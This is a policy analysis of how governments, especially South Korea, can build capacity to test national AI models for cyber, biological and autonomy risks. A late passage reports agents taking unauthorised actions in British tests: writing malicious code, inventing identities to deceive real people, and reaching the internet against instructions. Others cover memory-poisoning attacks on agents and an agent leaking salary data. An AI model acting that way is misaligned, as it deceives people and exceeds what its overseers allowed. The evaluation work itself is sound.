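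Spending more on computing doesn't increase the variety of situations in which a model is tested. Three hundred runs on one simulated network, or range, show precisely how a model does on that network. But if the model can't get past one type of login system there, it may fail all 300 runs and still be able to break into a company that doesn't use that system. AISI has only a few ranges, so it treats comparisons based on them as weaker evidence than its narrow tasks.

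Building another range takes experts, who have to design the computers and their weaknesses, make sure that an attack is possible, and check that the scoring works. AISI has published the price of a run but not the cost of building a range. As an invented example, if two specialists earning $150,000 a year each needed six months, their pay would total $150,000, enough for more than 3,000 runs with GLM-5.2. Under almost any realistic assumption, building a range would cost much more than a single run.

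Sharing ranges and question sets between countries would therefore save much more than sharing computing power. AISI has already made its testing software, Inspect, free for anyone to use. Private tasks are harder to share because they lose their value once developers can train on them, and the biological ones may contain sensitive information.

A full evaluation needs qualified testers as well as tasks. The European Commission's code requires testers to have both technical skill and knowledge of the danger they are testing for. It suggests that they have a doctorate or three years' relevant work experience, and that most evaluations be given at least 20 working days. Testers must try as hard as a real attacker would to draw out the model's abilities, and where possible they should have a version with the fewest safeguards. A country that borrowed a good range but skipped these steps could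 still get a falsely reassuring score.

### The quick check of Kimi K3

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 fell between a light check and a full evaluation. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. Moonshot made the model available through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes released their first results on 23 July and updated them on 12 August.

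The speed was useful here because the first results came out before the weights were due to be released. A government could use such a week to delay publishing its own model.

Testing quickly made the result less certain, because the institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench's 41 browser-attack tasks alone. The other models had taken more tests in more areas, so their estimates had smaller margins of error. Even a precise ExploitBench result would be weak evidence of how well Kimi K3 can break into a website or trick a user.

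Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. If every task were pass or fail, the margin of error on 32% would be about 14 points either way. Partial credit makes the real margin smaller, but CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark earlier that month, so a difference of two or three points between tests is apparently normal.

Kimi K3 also did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. If they were a random sample of similar flaws, its true success rate could be as high as about 7%. It completed the full attack on the simulated company in one of ten runs, which is consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%.

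The quick check still supported its two main conclusions. The strongest American models led by more than chance could explain on both tests, and one complete attack proved that Kimi K3 could carry one out. But a quick check is better at finding an ability than at ruling one out. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten runs 35% of the time, and the institutes could not then have reported that it was capable of a complete attack.

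The assessment did not cover biology, chemistry or autonomy. A government using it as a template for its own model would need to add at least a short test for each.

### A screen that triggers a full evaluation

The natural compromise is to screen every release and fully evaluate only those that look worrying. AISI's three tiers work this way. Similarly, under the EU's code, developers are expected to run lighter tests at set points, such as a certain date or amount of training compute, with deeper assessment if the results warrant it.

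However, a government can't simply copy AISI's trigger. AISI designed its tiers for frontier models and moves to the second tier when a model shows a relevant gain in a dangerous area over the previous state of the art. A model that trails the frontier would almost never show such a gain, so a national screen needs a trigger based on a fixed level of ability or on a comparison with the best open model.

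With a fixed level, the screen should also allow for measurement error and for gains after release. The EU's code requires a safety margin that takes account of both, as well as of safeguards that users might get round. As a rule:

Start a full evaluation if score + margin of error + allowance for later gains ≥ trigger level

Suppose the trigger is 1,000 points on CAISI's ability scale, about Opus 4.6's score. A national model scores 800, with a margin of error of 28 points. Without an allowance for later gains, the total is 828, which is below the trigger, so the government can stop there.

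Now suppose that users could close 40% of the gap to a frontier model at 1,260 points, as Kaunismaa and colleagues found with fine-tuning in chemistry. That adds 184 points and brings the total to 1,012, so the model needs a full evaluation. The chemistry result may not carry over to other abilities, and OpenAI found that fine-tuning its open model for hacking barely improved its performance. The size of the allowance can therefore determine whether a model needs a full evaluation, but there is little evidence for how large it should be.

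A larger margin of error also makes a full evaluation more likely. A hurried test with an error of 200 points would trigger one even with no allowance for later gains. A government that saves money on the light check will therefore send more harmless models to the expensive full evaluation, unless it ignores the error and accepts a higher risk of missing a dangerous model.

The screen could be fairly small, with private questions in biology and chemistry, a set of cyber and autonomy tasks, and about 30 runs on a cyber range. Testers would use a copy of the model that does not refuse requests, give it good tools, and run the leading open model on the same tasks. They should set the trigger for a full evaluation before they see the results, so that nobody can adjust it to suit a launch date. AISI prepares its methods and the outline of its reports before it gets access to a model.

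AISI's first two tiers take two to four weeks together, and the third takes several more weeks. A screen that began two weeks before launch would therefore find a problem too late for a full evaluation. AISI has considered doing most of the testing on an earlier version of a model, though it is unclear how similar the two versions have to be.

Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) describes the South Korean science ministry's reviews of its developers, which take place every six months until 2027. The ministry could add a screen for dangerous capabilities to each review. The country currently has no procedure for checking a model before release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). Its safety institute had evaluated 42 models by August, all of them already public.

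Some events after release should also prompt a new screen. AISI lists new tools, further training and better software for running models as agents. The result would come too late to affect the publication of an open-weight model, but it could still lead a ministry to restrict its own use of the model or alert the people who defend the country's networks.

### What the two sides could agree on

Supporters of light checks could accept most of this design, because a typical national model would only go through the screen. Supporters of early testing would get direct evidence of dangerous abilities for every release, which a rank or a count of operations can't provide. Both sides should also want a full evaluation of a security-focused model or one trained on unpublished biological data, since either might be ahead of every open model in the relevant skill.

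The two triggers would still lead to different results for a model that reaches a dangerous level after stronger open models have passed that level. The government would have to evaluate the model fully under a fixed trigger, but could stop at the screen under one based on the best open model. The trigger based on the best open model makes more sense if the only decision is whether to publish the weights and the screen shows that the model is weaker than the best open model in every relevant skill. The fixed trigger is better if ministries will also give the model access to their own files and networks, because outsiders' access to Kimi K3 doesn't make that any safer.

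Supporters of light checks and supporters of early testing would also disagree about how much to allow for later gains. The former could cite OpenAI's small gains in hacking, and the latter the large gains in chemistry. A government could narrow this disagreement by fine-tuning its own model once and measuring the change.

Biological risk would be hard to screen for under any trigger. Novices did far better on computer-based biology problems when they used models, but Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit in the laboratory. A written screen could therefore raise many false alarms, and only another human trial could settle each one. Supporters of light checks would see this as a reason to set the biological trigger high. Their opponents could answer that the expense and a few months' delay from a false alarm are better than publishing the weights of a dangerous model, which nobody can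 take back.

Finally, light checks depend on someone being available to follow up when they find a warning sign. Supporters of these checks would then call in outside testers, as the Apertus team did with a private security firm and two defence laboratories. That works if the testers have the right tasks ready and enough time. If they don't, the government has to choose between holding back its model and publishing it with the warning unresolved.

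## How long testing capacity takes to build

Before a government can test its model properly, it has to hire specialists, build or borrow the tasks, set up secure computers and get access to the model before release. The latest date on which it can begin follows from the crossing-date formula:

Latest start = frontier's crossing date + national model's lag − build time

Build time runs from the decision to start until the team can carry out a full evaluation. Suppose the national model is eight months behind the frontier and building the team takes 24 months. For the team to be ready when the national model crosses the hazardous threshold, work has to begin 16 months before the frontier crosses it. At that point no model has the dangerous ability, so the government would be spending money based on a forecast.

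A government can safely wait for frontier models to cross a capability threshold before it starts building testing capacity only if its own model trails them by at least as long as that capacity takes to build. The table shows the latest date to start building for a threshold that the frontier crossed in April 2026, when a model first completed an attack on AISI's simulated company.

| National model's lag | National model crosses | Latest start, 12-month build | Latest start, 24-month build |
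|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | August 2026 | August 2025 | August 2024 |
| 8 months | December 2026 | December 2025 | December 2024 |
| 14 months | June 2027 | June 2026 | June 2025 |
| 24 months | April 2028 | April 2027 | April 2026 |

Building testing capacity a year faster gains as much time as if the model trailed the frontier by an extra year, and the government has more control over how long the build takes. A cautious planner would assume the shortest plausible lag and the longest plausible build time. If a model is estimated to be 14 months behind the frontier, plus or minus five months, the planner would assume a lag of nine months.

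A government that starts building its testing team late can still hold its model back until the team is ready. If it starts on the day frontier models cross the capability threshold, it must delay the release by the build time minus the lag, or 16 months in the first example. If the length of tasks that frontier models can handle doubles every four months, it will grow 16-fold during that delay. Few ministries would accept such a delay for a model they had paid for, so a late start would probably lead to a release with little testing.

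### Britain's first two years

How early a government has to start therefore depends heavily on whether building testing capacity takes one year or two. Britain's institute, which dates from November 2023, made a lot of progress in its first year. *Our First Year*, by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reports that by its first anniversary it had evaluated 16 models and could run several testing exercises at once. It already had automated question sets, red-teaming by experts and human uplift studies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with it on tests of their most advanced models.

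Ilott and Leung estimate that building the tests takes "thousands of hours" of work. Even 10,000 hours is only about a year's work for six people. If that estimate is roughly right, hiring the right people, getting access to models and setting up secure computers probably take more calendar time than writing the tests. A government can't speed up those steps much by adding programmers.

The institute's more demanding tests appeared later. Its results for models released up to October 2025, almost two years after it opened, include laboratory protocols it had checked by experiment. It reported the first complete attack on its simulated company in April 2026, 29 months after opening. The institute may have had these tests ready well before it published the results, so the dates are upper limits on how long the tests took to build.

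Britain's record suggests that a government needs about a year to build a team that can screen models and do some expert testing, and perhaps two years or more to develop realistic tests of whether a model has crossed a threshold. These estimates count from November 2023, so any earlier preparation would add to them. Other countries could take longer, because many governments would find it harder to persuade the leading companies to cooperate.

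### South Korea's first two years

South Korea is the better test case because it has both a safety institute and an ambitious national programme. The institute opened on 27 November 2024.

| Date | Months since opening | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2 | The institute's list of evaluated models begins |
| December 2025 | 13 | First published result for a Korean model |
| February 2026 | 14 | Summary of a joint agent test with Singapore |
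| May 2026 | 18 | List of 42 evaluated models, without scores |
| June 2026 | 19 | Full report on the joint test, with detailed figures |
| October 2026 | 22 | Results on how well agents resist attacks |
| November 2026 | 24 | The director is still seeking an isolated test facility and access to models before release |

The institute evidently learned quickly how to run tests. But its first published domestic result was for Kakao, a Korean internet company that is not one of the government's chosen developers. Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Such scores provide little evidence about dangerous capabilities. The science ministry presented the evaluation as part of building its own testing capability.

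The May 2026 list covers about 16 months of work, from January 2025 to April 2026. It names the models and the items tested but gives no results, according to 이 (2026) in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. The institute has since promised more openness. Its 15 June 2026 report on the joint test with Singapore was in effect its first with detailed figures, though it identified the models only by letters.

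### Whether the institute has tested the national models

In August 2026 the ministry told Money Today that the institute had never evaluated a model before its release. In November the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said in an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다*, that it had carried out the safety evaluation for the national programme. Both statements could be true if the institute tested the first round's models after they came out, or if it did the work between August and November. 김 gives neither the date of the evaluation nor the areas it covered.

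Motif 3, the strongest Korean model, came out in July 2026, so it can't be on a list that ends in April. The ministry still gave the total as 42 in August. If that count was up to date, the institute had not evaluated Motif 3 by the time the ministry cut the model's developer from the programme.

The institute tested at least some models for cyber capability. The ministry told Money Today that its evaluations of Korean and foreign models included offensive cyber. The evidence of testing for weapons capability is weaker. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* names help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight, as examples of risks that need national attention, but this describes the institute's job and doesn't report any tests. After visiting the institute, 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, describes tests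 of the latest models for cybersecurity, national-security and autonomous-behaviour risks. "National security" could well include weapons, but the results for Kanana and for agents don't show what any model could contribute to a weapon.

The institute has therefore shown that it can test models, but not that it has fully evaluated a national one. If Korea needed 24 months from the institute's opening, the institute would be ready in November 2026. That would be soon enough for a threshold the frontier crossed in April 2026 only if Korea's best model is at least seven months behind in the relevant ability. Motif 3's lag on a general index was more than four months as a rough minimum, so it could be shorter or longer than seven months.

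### Agents, access and an isolated facility

In October 2026 the institute published test results for agents, which are models that can use tools and act on a user's behalf. Edaily's *AI 해킹 막을 모델 없다…잘못된 정보 심자 91.2%가 공격자 뜻대로* (2026) reports that none of the models tested could fully block outside attacks. The most successful attack planted false information in an agent's long-term memory, and it worked as the attacker intended an average of 91.2% of the time across seven models.

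These tests measure how easily an outsider can hijack an agent, not how well the agent could hack others. They are therefore relevant mainly to a ministry's own use of a national model, however far the model trails the frontier.

In the November interview, Kim Myung-joo said that question-and-answer tests are no longer enough, because testers have to watch an agent use several tools in a simulated environment until it finishes a task. In cyber tests, they follow the model as it finds a weakness, gets into a system and reaches its target. The tasks are longer and testers have to repeat them, so computing costs rise. Repeated runs with a single open model are still cheap, but the increase would be noticeable for an institute that tests dozens of models a year.

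He named access to models as one of the main unsolved problems. He said companies don't let an institute test their models just because it wants to, so Korea needs diplomacy and formal rules as well as technical skill. The institute or its ministry signed cooperation agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic between April and June 2026. These cover shared methods, tests in Korean and work on agents. Five months later, he was still asking for access to new models before their release.

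The institute has also asked the government for a test facility that Korean companies could share, cut off from outside networks. Recent British tests show why isolation matters. 권, in *오픈AI·앤스로픽 AI 에이전트, 보안 시험서 무단 행동…가짜 신원까지 생성*, reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in ten of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to trick real people into approving it.

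권 also reports that AISI said everything happened in a controlled test environment and caused no known damage. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's statement that some agents had acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI explained that in both of its cases the agent had reached the internet in a way that the prompt forbade. Telling an agent to stay offline is evidently less reliable than running it on a computer with no connection. Typical national models are less likely than Mythos 5 to escape the test environment, but the team will often want to run a stronger model on the same tasks for comparison.

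### When one ministry builds and tests

South Korea's science ministry runs the contest for national models. The institute that would test them is an affiliate of ETRI, a government research centre under the same ministry. If the institute found a national model dangerous, it would be telling the ministry to delay a project on which the ministry had staked its reputation.

The contest gives developers little reason to ask for such a finding. In the second round, 25 of the 40 benchmark points came from the Artificial Analysis index and the other 15 from a government agency's own benchmark, according to 서 (2026) in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*. Neither the benchmarks nor the expert and user evaluations included a separate score for safety. OhmyNews reports that the experts credited LG for managing risks, but they weighed this together with its business strategy and its work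 on agents. According to ZDNet Korea, the ministry described its first-round criteria as performance, cost, practical use and effect on the wider industry.

Secrecy makes the conflict of interest worse. 이 reports that people in the industry suspect the institute held back its scores partly because they would have shown how far the national models were behind foreign ones. That is speculation, and there is no sign that the institute has softened a result. But if it did, outsiders could not tell, because they can see only a list of names.

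Kim Myung-joo now promises to publish as much as possible unless the company concerned refuses, which gives the developer something close to a veto. The institute's September 2026 agreement with Kakao raises a similar problem. Newspim reporter 심 writes that Kakao will provide models for testing before and after deployment, along with the infrastructure for the tests. The two sides will review the results together and negotiate how much to publish. This is an improvement on testing only after release, but it gives Kakao a role in evaluating its own models.

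The institute's closeness to the ministry also has an advantage. Companies can refuse the director access, but the ministry decides which national developers get chips. It could make early access for the institute a condition of the next allocation, without waiting for a law that covers every company. A fully independent institute might find it harder to get access.

The ministry could keep this advantage and limit the damage from the conflict. Before anyone sees the scores, it could publish what would trigger a full evaluation. It could also arrange for another body, such as a parliamentary committee, to receive the full results when it does. A foreign institute could repeat some of the tests. In Britain, Ilott and Leung call a government plan to establish their institute in law a critical step towards the power and independence it needs.

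### The argument for waiting

A government that builds early may waste the money. If its model stays two years behind, specialists hired for full evaluations could wait years for a model that warrants one. Their tests would also become outdated, as AISI's longest cyber tasks did once Mythos Preview could solve them all. A team that started 16 months before the frontier crossed a threshold might have to rebuild much of its work before its own model crossed it.

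Japanese companies have made a commercial version of this argument. *AI セーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書 (2025 年度版)* (2026) records their views in a report from a Japan AI Safety Institute task force whose members included NTT, Fujitsu and Microsoft. They said that the return on safety investment is hard to see because success means that no accident happens, and that accepting some risk looks more rational than paying for tests as long as no accident has happened nearby. The companies were discussing ordinary business systems, and they presented this reasoning as an obstacle to overcome. A finance ministry may still reason the same way about a weak national model.

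The stronger objection is that testing takes specialists away from securing real networks. Someone who can build a realistic attack on a hospital's network for a test can also find security holes in a real one. Kimi K3 can already attack weakly defended networks, so fixing those holes protects patients now, while testing a national model that trails it might change nothing. A small country with ten such specialists should think hard before assigning them all to test its own model.

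But those ten people can split their time between jobs. AISI's first two tiers of testing take two to four weeks. If the national developer releases two models a year, screening them takes four to eight weeks, or about 8 to 15% of the team's time. The team could spend the rest on defence, on foreign models that citizens use, and on the agents that ministries want to install. South Korea's list of 42 already mixes domestic and foreign models. The team's skills therefore stay useful even if the national model stays weak, although a full evaluation would take people away from other work for several more weeks.

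Building testing capacity also costs little compared with building a competitive model. A hypothetical team of 12 specialists at $150,000 a year each would cost $3.6 million over two years, about 1% of the estimated $350 million budget of South Korea's programme. Computers and a secure facility would add to the cost, and the share would be much larger for a university project with a small budget.

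Together these replies make a good case for having some staff in place early, but not for employing every kind of specialist before the national model nears a threshold.

### Sharing the work

A government can get part of its testing capacity from other countries. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to make their testing compatible and ran several joint exercises within months. Britain has also published dozens of ready-made evaluations for Inspect, its free testing software, so a new institute doesn't have to write all its own tests.

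Sharing the work can help a smaller institute test models, as South Korea's exercise with Singapore shows. The two institutes gave agents 11 everyday office scenarios, such as personnel work and customer support, and checked whether they leaked sensitive data when no attacker was involved. In one case an agent looked up an employee's salary and summarised it for a colleague who had no right to see it. Large closed models did best and small open-weight ones were the most erratic, according to SBS's *급여 내역 마구 공유"…AI 에이전트 위험 경고 나왔다*.

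Reviewers also checked a tenth of the agents' runs by hand. Disagreement rates were 6% on accuracy and 18% on safety in Singapore, and 7% and 18% in Korea. The similar rates suggest that two institutes can apply the same method consistently. The high rates on safety suggest that safety verdicts need human checking wherever the test takes place.

Japan has left even more of the testing to others. Its institute published guides for companies in 2024 and a free testing tool in September 2025. The tool came with 258 questions, whose answers are marked by a second model, and a 92-item checklist for people to fill in. It has no pass mark, and the institute intends it mainly for comparing a system before and after a change. The material covers ten topics, from harmful content to data quality, so there can't be many questions on any one danger. The tool is cheap and useful for companies, but it wouldn't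 show whether a model could complete a cyberattack.

### Hiring testers

Private firms also sell testing. Kim Myung-joo wants them to do more of it, because judging whether a model helps someone make a dangerous chemical requires different experts from judging whether it harms teenagers. He said his institute can't do every safety evaluation itself and should help specialist firms reach an international standard.

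Many of the available tests do not measure dangerous capabilities. AIDX, a firm in Singapore, has a database of about 10,000 test cases covering areas such as threatening content, cultural bias and personal data, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ② AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'…AIDX가 키우는 싱가포르 제3자 검증 생태계*. Korea has a comparable public resource in AssurAI, a set of 9,560 test items in 35 categories that Kakao built with a university and a standards body as part of a ministry project. 정, in *카카오 경량 언어모델 '카나나-2', 글로벌 모델 안전성 앞섰다*, reports that Kakao then used it to test its own small models, which did better than similar ones from Google and Alibaba. A government that paid for more questions about offensive content still would not learn whether a model can help with weapons or hacking.

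Some outside firms have the skills to run these tests. The Apertus team hired one for its cyber tests, and OpenAI used SecureBio for biology. But even good firms make mistakes. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, an outside testing company, had made a configuration error that connected agents to the internet during a test. A government that hires testers still needs someone who can check the setup and tell a careful evaluation from a superficial one.

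### A small core with partners

The alternative to full national capacity is a small permanent team that screens every release and relies on partners for the rest of the testing. The build times in the table are rough estimates based on the British and Korean records.

| | Full national capacity | Small core with partners |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Specialists in cyber, biology, chemistry and autonomy | A few engineers, plus people able to judge outside work in each area |
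| Tests | Private question sets and ranges of its own | Borrowed tests, plus its own in the national language |
| Full evaluation | Done in-house | Done with a foreign institute, a defence laboratory or a hired firm |
| Build time | Two years or more | About a year |
| Latest start with an eight-month lag | At least 16 months before the frontier crosses | About four months before the frontier crosses |
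| Main weakness | Expensive, and idle if the model stays weak | Partners may be busy, unwilling or unable to share |

If a national model trails the frontier by 14 months, a government that chose the small core could start building it up to two months after a frontier model crossed the threshold. It would then be acting on a demonstrated danger, which answers much of the objection to building early.

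The core team has to test the model in the national language itself. Kim Myung-joo points out that a model can get different safety results in Korean and in English, so a score from abroad doesn't establish how it behaves at home. The team also has to track how far the national model trails the frontier, obtain a copy that doesn't refuse requests, and have computers ready for partners to use, but it doesn't need a virologist on staff for any of this work.

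The plan's main weakness is its reliance on partners. Foreign institutes concentrate on the frontier, so they may give low priority to a request to examine a model a year behind, and they may not want to share private biology test questions with a new team. South Korea reached agreements with the three leading AI companies 17 to 19 months after its institute opened. If agreements with testers took as long, a government would lose most of the time it saved by building only a small core team. It can start negotiating these agreements before it hires anyone.

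An American plan from August 2026 would be a poor template for such agreements because it might exclude open-weight models, which include most national ones. Money Today reports that White House officials and company executives discussed leaving those models out and giving government testers access to the most advanced closed models for up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is long enough for a screen, but probably not for a full evaluation with human trials.
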